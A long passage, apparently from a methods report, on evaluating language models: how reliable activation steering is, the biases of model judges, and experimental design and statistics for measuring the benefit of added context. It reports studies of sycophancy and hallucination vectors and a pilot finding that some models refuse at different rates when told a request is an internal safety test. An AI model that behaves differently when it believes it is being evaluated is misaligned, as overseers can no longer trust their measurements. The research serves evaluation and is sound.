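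DeepSeek's written answers showed a real improvement, although its scores had suggested it was merely being contrary. Three people rated the answers, and when steered, DeepSeek stated the correct fact 17 percentage points more often when the user was wrong and 3 points more often when the user was right. Qwen gained less than 2 points when the user was wrong, which is one fact in 64. The comparison with control vectors relied on an automatic judge that failed its accuracy check, so it isn't clear whether DeepSeek needed this particular vector to improve.

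### The meaning or the letter

A vector built from multiple-choice questions may move the model towards the idea behind an answer or just towards its letter. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) separates these two effects by changing the letters after building the vector.

Researchers tested steering vectors with questions about whether a behaviour is taboo, normal or expected in a given situation. For example, cooking food on a boat is expected of the chef and taboo for the engineer. In the prompts used to build the vectors, A always meant taboo, B normal and C expected. To get a vector from "taboo" to "expected", the researchers took the model's activations just before it judged cases like the chef and subtracted its activations just before it judged cases like the engineer. They then tested the same vector on prompts in which A meant expected, B taboo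 and C normal. The vector should now favour A if it carries the meaning, but should still favour C if it carries the letter.

With the original labels, vectors of this kind raised the log-odds of the target answer by an average of 4.63 across four models, after subtracting the effect of random vectors of equal length. This multiplies the odds of that answer by about a hundred. With the new labels, the preference for the old letter was still 3.00, while the preference for the intended meaning was −0.33. Across all five rearrangements of the labels, the letter effect ranged from 3.00 to 4.13 and the meaning effect from −0.97 to 2.18. The highest meaning effect came from an arrangement that left "taboo" on A, so the letter and the meaning still partly agreed.

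These vectors had a much larger effect than random directions, the usual control, so that comparison would not have revealed the problem. Steering towards C is a specific, repeatable effect of the vector, but not the effect it is named for.

Gao and colleagues traced the letter effect to when they recorded the activations, which was after the model had read the list of options. When they instead recorded them at the end of the description, before the options appeared, the letter effect fell by 98%. They also found that a component with 15% of the vector's squared length carried 96% of the letter effect. Removing this component didn't make the rest of the vector follow the meaning any better.

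Steering doesn't always follow an option's letter. On a set of questions about whether actions are bad, acceptable or good, it followed the meaning more than the letter in all five rearrangements. Qwen followed the meaning more on a test of logical relations, and on the taboo questions when Gao and colleagues varied the order of the options and replaced the letters with other symbols. The other three models followed the letter in both tests. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, unsteered models adapted to new labels, but the effect of steering did not reverse with the labels.

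Words can cause the same confusion as letters. In one set of pairs that Luo and colleagues used to build vectors, the wanted answer always began with "No" and the unwanted one with "Yes". A vector that only favoured "No" would make the model seem to resist flattery when the user was wrong, and seem contrary when the user was right.

### From multiple choice to free text

Most people who use a steered model want it to write, so testing whether it chooses A or B doesn't reflect how they use it. This was a central complaint of Pres, Ruis and colleagues in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* (2024). They asked that tests of steering resemble open-ended use, account for how confident the model is in its words, allow comparison between behaviours, and include an informative baseline.

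In one example, a model steered with the corrigibility vector was asked to authorise a change to a more formal tone. When given options, it picked "Yes, I authorize this change," but when it had no options, it replied that it could not change its tone without proper authorisation.

Pres and colleagues then measured how steering changed the likelihood of answers that GPT-4 had written to open-ended questions. The results for corrigibility were erratic, and a sycophancy vector had almost no effect on whether the model preferred true statements to false ones. A vector meant to reduce made-up facts did better, mainly by making false answers less likely. They concluded that some methods worked less well than earlier reports had suggested. Their test was only partly open-ended, because the steered model didn't have to write any answers itself.

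Gao and colleagues had steered models write free text, using Panickssery and colleagues' vectors for three behaviours. The hallucination vector, which encourages made-up facts, increased the behaviour in both multiple-choice questions and free text. The refusal vector had a large effect in multiple choice but no detectable effect in free text. The sycophancy vector slightly lowered the multiple-choice score but made the written answers more sycophantic by 1.1 points on a 0 to 10 scale. Panickssery and colleagues had seen a similar split, so multiple-choice tests can understate a vector's effect as well as overstate it.

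### Answers that move the wrong way

An average effect can also hide many failures. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, applied contrastive activation addition to 36 sets of questions, each about a different behaviour, with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. The average effect across the sets was positive, but on about a third of the questions, steering made the wanted answer less likely relative to the other one. This share ranged from 3% for the most reliable behaviour to 50% for the least reliable, where the vector pushed as many answers away from the target as towards it. (Many of these shifts were probably too small to change the answer.)

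The pairs used to build a steering vector give some indication of how reliably it will work. If their differences all point in a similar direction, the average represents each of them well, and Braun and colleagues found that steering was then stronger and failed less often. When the differences pointed in scattered directions, the results were less consistent. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026), a longer account of the work, concludes that steering is unreliable when no single straight direction represents the behaviour well.

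Braun and colleagues built steering vectors with seven prompt formats, which differed in whether they included instructions, worked examples or a ready-made answer. Vectors from the different formats worked about equally well on average, even though those for the same behaviour sometimes pointed in very different directions, with cosine similarities as low as 0.07. Like the results for the control vectors in *SteerCheck*, this suggests that steering in many different directions can change the same behaviour.

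Agreement between pairs also makes sign-randomized controls more similar to the real vector. So if the coin tosses aren't balanced, this control is hardest to beat for vectors built from pairs that agree, which Braun and colleagues found to be the most reliable.

### Costs to other abilities

A vector that produces the right behaviour may still harm the model's performance on other tasks. Panickssery and colleagues tested their vectors on 570 MMLU questions and reported no significant effect. The average probability of the right answer was 63% without steering and between 57% and 65% with it. But they had reduced each question to two options, so guessing would score 50%. Subtracting the hallucination vector lowered the average to 57%, which removed almost half of the model's lead over guessing.

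Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger check in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, with 23 methods and two Gemma models. They tried to make the models bring a given concept into their answers, for up to 500 concepts. They scored how clearly the concept appeared, from 0 to 2, and tracked eleven other measures, including fluency, general knowledge, mathematics, social bias and resistance to harmful requests.

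The comparison also included a prompt that asked the model to mention the concept, with no steering vector. No activation steering method produced a stronger effect than this prompt without also doing more damage overall. A-PSR, which learns a vector and varies its strength from token to token, raised the 9-billion-parameter model's concept score by 1.30 points but worsened the eleven other measures by an average of 12% of their range. Weighting the measures differently hardly changed how the steering methods compared with prompting.

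The next table shows results for the same model on 50 of the concepts, with English prompts. All scores run from 0 to 2. The mean-difference method is closely related to contrastive activation addition, and the random control computes its vector the same way but first shuffles the labels that mark which examples contain the concept.

| Method | Gain in concept score | Loss of relevance to the question | Loss of fluency |
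|---|---|---|---|
| Request in the prompt | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| A-PSR | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Mean difference | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Random control | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

The mean-difference vector does carry the concept, since shuffling the examples removed nearly all of the gain. The random control hardly affected relevance or fluency either, so it may have been a weaker intervention. *SteerCheck* avoids this mismatch by equalising the dose. Compared with prompting the model with a written request, the mean-difference vector achieved less than half the gain and reduced relevance about ten times as much.

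Steering still has uses that a prompt doesn't cover. A-PSR made the model express the concepts more strongly than the written request did, and its user can adjust the strength gradually. At low strength, some vectors also slightly improved other abilities. On MMLU, these gains disappeared or became losses when Yang, Jiang and colleagues reversed the vectors, so the gains didn't come from small disturbances in general.

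Steering can do more damage even when its intended effect looks unchanged. With the smaller Gemma model, the mean-difference vector raised the concept score by 0.31 both for English prompts and for prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. But relevance fell by 0.27 in English and by 0.61 in the other languages, while fluency fell by 0.26 in English and by 0.58 in the others.

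## Who decides that the new answer is better?

Multiple-choice questions have an answer key, but a request for a summary, some advice or a well-written program usually doesn't. Anyone who claims that added context or steering improved such an answer has to choose a standard of quality. The standard could be automatic tests, a reference answer, the opinion of experts or users, or an evaluation by another language model. These standards don't all measure the same thing, so an answer can get better by one and worse by another.

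For code, tests are the closest thing to an answer key. They show that a program does what the tests check, but not that anyone would want to use it. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three Python projects to review 296 AI-written changes without telling them whether a person or a model had written each one. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their judgments. The models dated from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better. Valid solutions can also fail tests because, as OpenAI points out, developers often write tests to check one specific change.

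A reference answer is one written in advance for a grader to compare with the new answer. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced correct references with random wrong ones and asked models to grade by them. On science questions, GPT-5 still followed the reference in 95.3% of its verdicts, but GPT-4o's figure fell from 98.5% to 49.8% because it often relied on its own beliefs. If retrieved documents lead a model to an up-to-date answer but the reference is old, a judge like GPT-5 will probably mark the improvement as a mistake. A judge like GPT-4o may ignore the reference, but its own beliefs may also be out of date.

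Experts can judge work that has no single right answer, though they often disagree. METR also asked its maintainers to review human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. In *BenGER* (2026), a study of German legal reasoning, the highest and lowest marks that reviewers gave the same answer differed by 23.9 points on average.

Researchers often report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which allows for chance:

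kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), two researchers compared 400 pairs of answers and agreed on 66.5% of them. Chance alone would have produced about 35% agreement, so kappa was 0.48.

User preference is the right standard for whether people enjoy an answer, but a weak one for whether the advice is sound, because users may not notice what an expert would. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) compares ratings of emotional support on three qualities. Agreement between ordinary people's average rating and the experts' average was 0.41 to 0.53, while agreement between two model judges and the experts was 0.63 to 0.72.

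Model judges are cheap enough to run thousands of times, and they often agree with experts about as well as experts agree with each other. *PRBench* (2025) reports a kappa of about 0.60 between two model judges and experts on professional tasks, and 0.59 between experts. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found agreement between 66% and 96% across 13 studies, with a median of 83%. But in one of those studies, a judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time and with the majority of experts only 51%. In *BenGER*, a model judge passed a statistical test for replacing an expert on answers written by people but failed it on answers written by models, which are the kind this report is about.

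### Choosing between two answers

Many evaluations show a judge two answers side by side and ask which is better, so nobody has to define what a 7 out of 10 means. The psychologist Louis Thurstone worked out a theory of such choices in 1927, which he called the law of comparative judgement. He assumed that each item makes an impression that varies from one occasion to the next, and that people choose whichever item makes the stronger impression at that moment. If the impressions vary normally,

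chance of choosing A = Φ((average for A − average for B) ÷ standard deviation of the difference)

where Φ is the share of the normal curve below a given value. If A's average is a quarter of a standard deviation higher than B's, people will choose A about 60% of the time.

The Bradley–Terry formula does much the same job with simpler arithmetic. It gives each item a positive number called its strength:

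chance that A beats B = strength of A ÷ (strength of A + strength of B)

Suppose a judge compares answers with and without added context on 100 questions. It prefers the answer with context on 55, prefers the baseline on 35 and calls the other 10 ties. Without the ties, the answer with context wins 55 of 90 comparisons, or 61%, which makes its strength 55 ÷ 35 = 1.57 times the baseline's. *LaoBench* counts a tie as half a win for each side, which would give 60% here. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) discards ties to estimate how easily one could detect a difference in the best case.

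How ties are counted matters more when there are many. If the judge had recorded 11 wins, 7 losses and 82 ties, the win rate without ties would still be 61%, but counting ties as half-wins would give 52%. A split at least as uneven as 11 to 7 would occur by chance 48% of the time. It is safer to report wins, losses and ties separately, as with corrected and broken answers.

Now suppose the judge can't call a tie and has to pick a winner for all 82 equal pairs, using any difference it can see. If it always picks the longer answer, and the context made the answer longer in 70% of those pairs, the context's win rate rises from 52% to 68% even though the answers are the same as before. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) points out that a forced choice also leaves no record of whether the judge was sure or undecided.

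Model judges do pick winners between nearly equal answers. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave two older OpenAI models 29 pairs of good answers, 50 times each. When the models scored the answers separately, the average gaps were 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10, and neither model scored one set of answers significantly higher overall. When the models compared the answers directly, they usually picked a winner, but on average 13.6% of their verdicts differed from their majority verdict on the same pair.

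A small gap between scores doesn't prove that two answers are equally good, though. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 gave both answers the same score in about two thirds of pairs, partly because it used only about 20 different scores. When asked to compare the answers directly, with ties still allowed, it found real differences that the scores had hidden. *Perceptual Differences and Preferences in Speech Enhancement* (2026) notes that researchers still debate how a "no preference" option affects listening tests. It gave listeners that option, contrary to the international standard for such tests.

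### What model judges prefer

Strength in the Bradley–Terry formula reflects anything that makes a judge prefer an answer. Added context often makes answers longer and more specific, with more sources, so a judge that favors these features can report a benefit even if the answers are no more correct or useful.

#### The first answer

Awuni and colleagues had four families of open models compare answers in both orders, for 9,312 judgements. The judges chose the first answer 77.8% of the time, and in 55.4% of pairs they chose a different winner when the order was reversed. Random indecision can't explain this, because under the 2p(1 − p) formula, the results of two identical runs would differ at most 50% of the time.

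*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) found almost no order effect in five other models, but it tested them on pairs of identical answers, where a tie is the obvious verdict. Judges may rely on the order only when the answers look different and neither is clearly better.

The usual remedy is to run each comparison in both orders and count it as a tie if the verdict reverses. This stops the order from favouring either answer, but it also discards any real preference in the reversed pairs, which were more than half of the total in the study by Awuni and colleagues. Randomising the order also removes the advantage on average, but leaves more noise in each verdict.

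#### Longer and more polished text

Soumik wrote pairs of answers with the same content, so an unbiased judge should call a tie. In one set, one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other. In another, one answer had markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, and the other was plain prose. The table shows the share of pairs in which each judge preferred the longer or formatted answer, minus the share in which it preferred the other.

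| Judge | Longer answer | Markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +40 points | +76 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +24 points | +72 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −12 points | +68 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +44 points | +40 points |
| GPT-4o | −4 points | +10 points |

The formatting may have made the answers easier to read. To check, Soumik asked two people to compare 30 of the markdown pairs, and they preferred markdown 57% of the time on average. Four of the five judges preferred it 73 to 97% of the time on the same pairs.

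One way to control for length is to add it to the Bradley–Terry model. In the example with 55 wins and 35 losses, the logarithm of the strength ratio is 0.45. Suppose the answers with context are 100 words longer on average, and comparisons between answers of different lengths show that 100 extra words add 0.35 to this logarithm. That leaves 0.10 for everything else, so answers with context would win only 52.5% of comparisons against answers of equal length without it.

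But a longer answer can be better because it says more. When Soumik cut answers short, each of the five judges correctly preferred the complete version 88 to 100% of the time. If added context helps a model include a warning it would otherwise have omitted, controlling for length may remove part of a real benefit. Setting the same word limit in both conditions avoids this problem, if short answers are acceptable.

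#### Answers with sources

Retrieved documents often lead a model to cite sources, and model judges may favor answers that do. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) tested newer judges on pairs of answers with the same content, one of which had source labels and similar signs of evidence. GPT-5.5 chose the answer with sources 85.8% of the time, although it could have called a tie. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 50.9% of the time and DeepSeek V4-Flash 47.2%. Source labels had a much larger effect than added text of similar length, so length doesn't explain the preference.

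Instructing the judges to ignore citations reduced this bias, but stricter instructions also led them to call more ties when the answer without sources was better. Zhao and colleagues tested this with 100 pairs they wrote, in which both answers reached the right conclusion but the one without sources gave a more complete chain of reasoning. Two people agreed that it was better in 91 of the pairs. Having a model strip the citations from both answers before the comparison worked better, preserving 96.5 to 100% of the verdicts for the better answer. When one answer was wrong, the judges chose the correct one at least 93% of the time under all the reported instructions, so this bias matters most when the answers are close in quality.

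#### A familiar style

Model judges also tend to favour answers from their own model family. Awuni and colleagues found that answers got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from a judge in the same family than from other judges. They compared different judges on the same family's answers because comparing one judge's support for different families confuses bias with quality. The latter method gave the Qwen judge a bias of 16 points and the Yi judge none, mainly because Qwen's answers were better, while the former gave both a bias of 7.6 points.

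Judges may prefer text from their own model family partly because it is familiar. Such text was more predictable to them, and controlling for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%. If the same model writes both the baseline answer and the one with context, the judge's preference for that model's family should mostly cancel out. But if a model from the judge's family wrote the added explanation or instructions, the new answer may repeat their wording and gain an advantage.

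Judges also respond to labels. *The Silent Judge* (2025) reports that they favoured answers labelled as new over those labelled as old, and answers labelled as human over those labelled as a model's. A label such as "with retrieved documents" could easily have a similar effect, so the judge shouldn't be told which condition produced an answer. Phrases in the answer such as "according to the documents provided" can still reveal the condition and may have to be removed too.

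### Pairs from the same condition

An experimenter can check how often a judge picks a winner when the context hasn't changed by running the model twice in the baseline condition and mixing those pairs in with the real comparisons. If the judge picks a winner in 85 of 100 baseline pairs, then picking one in 90 of 100 real comparisons is little evidence that the context had any effect. Which answer wins still matters, because neither of two baseline runs should win more than half the time on average.

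The two answers need to differ in wording. Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, named their study after the small current that flows through a light sensor in the dark. They first gave three open models pairs of exact copies, and the models called a tie every time. Then they used 60 pairs of differently worded answers that met the same requirements from a checklist, in both orders:

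| Judge | Picked a winner | Picked the same position in both orders |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 100% of comparisons | 58 of 60 pairs |
| Qwen 2.5, 14B | 99% | 32 of 60 |
| Qwen 2.5, 32B | 26% | 5 of 60 |

The 8-billion-parameter Llama model was almost always just choosing by position. The middle model chose the same answer in both orders in 27 pairs, so repeating the comparison would make its preference look solid. (Nobody checked independently that the answers were equally good in every respect, so some of these preferences may have had a reason.)

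Stricter instructions to pick a winner only when one answer had a clear advantage reduced the largest model's rate of false preferences from 26% to zero. But they also reduced how often it detected that one answer met an extra requirement, from 94% to 50%. A low false-preference rate is therefore reassuring only if the judge can still detect real differences, which can be tested with pairs where one answer is known to be better. A judge can do both on some tasks. Three newer models rated all 96 pairs of equivalent programs as ties and usually chose a working program over a faulty one.

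Two runs of the same condition may differ in quality, so not every preference between them is false. Their answers also have about the same length and format on average, so a judge that always favours longer answers will pass a check on direction. That judge will still favour answers written with the context if the context makes them longer. Detecting this bias requires pairs like Soumik's, which differ only in length or format.

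### A judge that sees the added context

Showing the judge the documents that the model used lets it check the answer against them, but can also change its verdict on the same answer. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (Guerra, Qu and Hu, 2026), models answered questions after reading opinions attributed to six people. Six judges then rated each final answer twice, once with the opinions and once without. Seeing the opinions changed the judges' ratings of identical answers. With some judges, this made the opinions' effect on the answers look larger than it did in the blind ratings, and with others it made the effect look smaller.

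Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) show in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* how a judge can come to reward agreement with the context. They wrote answers citing technical standards that newer ones had replaced. For each answer, the judges saw the titles, dates and summaries of both the old standard and its replacement, and could work out from these that the cited standard was out of date. In one condition, they also saw a record that omitted the replacement and listed the old standard as still in force. The table shows how many of the 24 errors each judge caught.

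| Judge | Documents only | With the incomplete record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

Changing the record to say only that no replacement was recorded, which was true, didn't solve the problem. Warning the judges that the record was incomplete helped Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude regain most of the catches they had lost, but it also brought back false alarms about documents that were still valid.

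Suppose someone adds the same faulty record to the answering model's prompt. The model cites the old standard because the record lists it as current, and a judge with the same record approves. The score rises while the answers get worse, because the score measures uptake, or how closely the answers follow the context. Uptake is a reasonable goal for a summary, which should match its source, but not for an answer to a factual question. Cronbach and Furby similarly warned that tests given before and after practice may measure different things, even when their scores are on the same scale.

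Letting the judge investigate for itself may not be enough. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes two judges that checked whether a database had moved to a new system. Both confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived, but the one that had received a false warning from a supposed expert still judged the work a failure.

Hiding all the evidence from the judge isn't ideal either. Guerra and colleagues had judges rate answers known to be correct. The judges rated them highly 73.3% of the time without an answer key and 97.5% of the time with one. So it is better to give the judge independent evidence, identical for both conditions, than to show it the context under test.

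### Checking the judge against experts

A judge that agrees well with experts overall can still distort a comparison. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, 2026), models turned true and false lists of facts into sentences, and judges rated from 1 to 5 how faithful the sentences were to the lists. DeepSeek V4 Pro rated the sentences from false lists 0.177 points lower than those from true lists, which suggests that models are less faithful to facts they don't believe. With another judge, Kimi K3, the difference was only 0.049 points.

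The researchers also rated 648 of the sentences themselves. Compared with their ratings, Kimi's were too generous by 0.35 points on true lists and by 0.16 on false ones. Equal errors would have cancelled in the subtraction, but these leave a false difference of 0.19, several times the size of the effect measured with Kimi's ratings. Experts therefore need to label outputs from both conditions to compare the judge's errors with and without the context.

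The experts also need to label some answers that weren't used to set up the judge. Kochelka and colleagues adjusted their instructions until DeepSeek's ratings of 540 sentences matched their own more closely, reaching a weighted kappa of 0.555. Weighted kappa measures agreement and counts large disagreements more heavily. On 108 new sentences, DeepSeek's score fell to 0.350, while Kimi's, with the same instructions, stayed at 0.71.

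A small sample of expert labels can show that a judge is badly wrong, but it can't confirm a small gain. Suppose an expert and a judge each pick a winner in 100 pairs and disagree on 20, with the judge favouring the context in 10 and the baseline in 10. The estimated bias of the judge is then zero, with a standard error of √(0.2 ÷ 100), or about 4.5 percentage points. If the judge reports a 55% win rate for the context, its bias could still account for all of the apparent benefit.

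## What experiment would separate real benefit from mere change?

Even a perfect judge can show only that the answers improved, not that the content of the added context improved them. To isolate the effect of the content, an experiment needs more than two conditions, or arms.

### Decisions before the first run

Suppose a company wants to know whether passages from its product manuals help a model answer customers' questions. It should choose the questions before seeing how the model does on them, because answers to questions picked for their bad results tend to improve on a second run even without the passages.

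A question can't show a benefit from added context if the model always answers it correctly or would fail it with any context. Khatri therefore ran OpenAI's Codex on 84 candidate coding tasks to look for borderline ones, which it solved only some of the time. But of the 15 tasks in the final experiment that both Codex and Claude Code attempted, six were borderline for only one of the two agents. So screening has to use the model under test, and the screening runs shouldn't count as baseline runs. The measured gain applies only to borderline questions, so it will overstate the benefit across all questions.

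The company also has to decide on the outcome, the main comparison and when to stop. Farmanfarmaian (2026), in *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?*, shows why stopping matters. In that experiment, a model with 4 billion parameters read four earlier attempts at a competition maths problem and then wrote its own answer. On the first 30 problems, a comparison with solving the problem afresh gave a p-value of 0.11. Farmanfarmaian had a rule, written before collecting the second set, to add 30 more problems if the p-value fell between 0.05 and 0.15. Extending an experiment because its result is nearly significant gives luck a second chance, so Farmanfarmaian split the usual 5% threshold between the two stages. The combined result passed narrowly, at 2.4% against a limit of 2.5%. (Farmanfarmaian worked out this correction only after collecting the data.)

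The company then runs every question several times in every arm, interleaving runs from different arms. Whoever scores the answers shouldn't know which arm each came from.

### The arms

Each arm in this design tests a different explanation for a change in the answers.

| Arm | What the model receives | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, run repeatedly | The question alone | Chance |
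| Paraphrase | The question in other words | Sensitivity to wording |
| Placebo context | The question and equally long passages about other products | The length and presence of extra text |
| Real context | The question and the relevant passages | |
| Altered context | The same passages with the key facts removed or reversed | Anything about the passages except those facts |

Suppose the model scores 60% at baseline, 57% with the placebo and 63% with the real passages. Then

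effect of the content = real − placebo = 6 points

benefit of adding the context = real − baseline = 3 points

If the company only wants to know whether to add the passages, the 3 points matter. The 6 points show that the passages contain something useful and that the company might gain up to 3 more points by shortening them.

*Real minus baseline* can be larger or smaller than *real minus placebo*. *From Context to Skills* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 solved 11.1% of tasks without skills, 16.5% with skills written for the material at hand, and 12.5% with skills written for different material. The content therefore accounts for 4.0 of the 5.4 points gained. On tasks that involved applying a system of rules, the model scored 14.8% without skills, 17.6% with matching skills, and 13.5% with mismatched ones, so the effect of the content was 4.1 points, although the gain over the baseline was only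 2.8.

The placebo has to match the real context in length. In *Do Small Models Use the Law You Give Them?* (2026), a test on Bangladeshi law, the first placebo was only about a quarter as long as the retrieved text. The researchers replaced it with unrelated sections of law with a median length of 2,000 characters, compared with 2,002 for the retrieved sections. For a Llama model with 3 billion parameters answering in Bangla, the paper's measure of context-specific gain was 8.1 points against no context but only 2.9 against the new placebo. For the 1-billion-parameter version, the gain barely changed, from 4.5 to 4.0, so each model needs its own placebo runs.

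The experiment needs a baseline arm in which the model doesn't see the added context, because otherwise a harmful effect can look like a benefit. In Farmanfarmaian's experiment, when all four of the earlier attempts shown to the model were wrong, it found the right answer 15.5% of the time, compared with 27.7% on the same problems when it saw no attempts. Without that comparison, the 15.5% could suggest that the model benefited by combining useful steps from several failed attempts.

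#### Removing or reversing the content

The altered context is the closest control, because it keeps the topic, style and layout of the real one. But deleting facts also shortens the text, so the deletion needs its own control. In *Recompute or Reuse?*, Fan, Fu and colleagues (2026) had 16 models reason about an image, then gave them a different image along with their old reasoning, which now supported a wrong answer. Deleting the evidence from the old reasoning shifted the models' preference towards the right answer by an average of 2.07 on a logarithmic scale. Deleting an equally long part that contained no evidence shifted it by only 0.06. The models were therefore relying on the old evidence, and the length of the text hardly mattered.

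Changing a fact in the context shows whether the model uses it. If the manual gives a two-year warranty and the altered passage says three, a model that relies on the passage should answer three. Farmanfarmaian replaced the wrong final answers in the earlier attempts with other wrong answers and left the reasoning alone. The model then gave one of the inserted answers 6.8 percentage points more often than it otherwise would have (95% interval 2.3 to 11.8). But masking the final answers did not measurably improve accuracy, so the model's use of them doesn't explain why the attempts did harm.

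It also helps to include a context that is sure to work, to check that the experiment can detect a benefit. Farmanfarmaian created problems in which two wrong attempts each supplied one of the two numbers needed for the answer. The model solved 76.7% of them with the attempts and none without. *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* used a placebo matched to within 1% of the real skill's length, but no skill known to help. As the paper acknowledges, its finding of no benefit therefore doesn't show whether its tasks could have revealed one.

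### A protocol with checks built in

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*, designed an experiment of this kind to see whether models behave differently when told that a request is a test. They wrote 20 requests, some harmful and some harmless, each in two wordings. One sentence before the request presented it as part of an internal safety evaluation, as a message from a live user, or as a standalone request. The rest of the prompt stayed the same. They collected seven answers to each version, for a total of 840 per model.

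They planned a check for each rival explanation. If models are merely sensitive to wording, changing the sentence in front should have no more effect than rewording the request. If they react because they remember requests from published tests, the effect should nearly vanish for unfamiliar ones. The standalone version shows which of the other two versions caused a difference. OLMo-3-Instruct refused 59.3% of the requests presented as a test and 55.0% of those presented as live, a difference that could easily be chance. But it refused only 47.5% of the standalone requests, significantly fewer than when it was told of a test, an effect that would have been easy to miss without the standalone version.

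Burnat and Davidson removed the added sentence before showing each answer to a model judge, so the judge couldn't react to it. They then repeated the scoring with a second judge. Three of the four other models differed significantly from OLMo in how the test sentence affected their harmful answers when scored by the first judge, but only one did when scored by the second. The judges were asked different questions: the first, whether the model had helped with the harmful request, and the second, whether the answer contained unsafe material.

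This was a small pilot, and Burnat and Davidson postponed several checks, including the comparison with the effect of wording, the test for familiar requests and a human review of whether the two wordings were equivalent. The phrase "internal safety evaluation" mentions both safety and testing, so either could have made the model more cautious.

### Is 22 against 16 more than luck?

In the 200-question example from the start, added context corrected 22 answers and broke 16, and accuracy rose from 60% to 63%. McNemar's test uses only the 38 questions whose verdict changed. If the context were equally likely to correct and to break an answer, each change would be like a coin toss, so

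p = 2 × chance of 22 or more heads in 38 tosses ≈ 0.42

A split at least this uneven would occur 42% of the time by luck alone. With 38 changes, the split would have to be at least 26 to 12, a net gain of 7 points, to reach the usual 5% threshold. This exact calculation doesn't rely on the normal curve, so it suits small tests.

The same counts give the standard error of the net gain. With all quantities written as shares of the N questions,

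paired standard error = √( (corrected + broken − net gain²) ÷ N )

The standard error is √(0.1891 ÷ 200), or 3.1 points, which gives a 95% interval from about −3 to +9. With only the two accuracy scores, we would have to treat them as results from separate sets of questions, and the standard error would be 4.9 points. Pairing removes the variation that comes from some questions being harder than others. Without pairing, the experiment would need 500 questions to be as precise. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends analysing differences question by question.

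To have an 80% chance of detecting a gain at the 5% level, an experimenter needs about

N = 7.85 × (corrected + broken) ÷ net gain²

If 19% of verdicts change and the true gain is 3 points, the test needs 7.85 × 0.19 ÷ 0.0009, or about 1,650 questions. If the context corrected 3% of the answers and introduced no errors, about 260 would be enough. A 10-point gain with 19% of verdicts changing would take about 150. Kotawala warns in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* that a common shortcut, which widely used software reproduces, gives only half the required number when two scores are close.

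When each question is run several times, its result can fall between right and wrong, and a paired bootstrap is more convenient. The experimenter draws 200 questions at random from the 200, allowing repeats, and calculates the net gain for that draw. Each drawn question keeps all its results from both arms, which preserves the pairing. After several thousand draws, the middle 95% of the gains form the interval. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) shows that this method and the coin-toss test lead to nearly the same conclusion when many verdicts change.

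Treating every run as a separate question would make the interval far too narrow. Farmanfarmaian had 220 sets of four wrong attempts, but they came from only 55 problems, so the test treated each problem as one observation. Only about 20 problems had different average scores in the two arms and could contribute to the result.

#### Questions that come in groups

Different questions can also be too much alike. If ten of the company's questions are about the same page of a manual, one good passage may fix them all. The usual correction for groups of m questions is

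design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. Dividing the number of questions by the design effect gives the number of unrelated questions that would be equally informative.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured this with school maths problems made from templates, which keep the same story but change the numbers. A model's score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when ten templates supplied ten each. With ρ at about 0.74, the formula gives a design effect of 7.7, so the 100 problems from ten templates gave about as much information as 13 unrelated ones. Coding tasks from the same software project were much less correlated, and 40 tasks from two projects gave about as much information as 26 random ones.

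A bootstrap that resamples whole groups of questions accounts for the correlation within groups if there are enough of them. In Qiu's tests, intervals that should have contained the true score 95% of the time did so 85% of the time with ten templates, 53% with two software projects and never with one project. These figures are for a single score. A comparison of two arms depends on the correlation between gains, which could be lower because subtracting one arm's score from the other's on each question removes the difficulty that the questions share.

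### More questions or more runs?

Wang divides the uncertainty in a result into prediction noise, which comes from a model's varying answers to the same question, and data noise, which comes from which questions were sampled. Repeating the test on the same questions reduces only the prediction noise. A model that gave the same answers every time would have no prediction noise, but its score could still differ on another set of questions.

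HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, shows how much this matters. For two models that each solve about half of them, Wang estimates the smallest difference that would be significant at the 5% level:

| Analysis | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run | 11 points |
| Unpaired, many runs averaged | 8 points |
| Paired, one run | 8 points |
| Paired, many runs averaged | 2 to 4 points |

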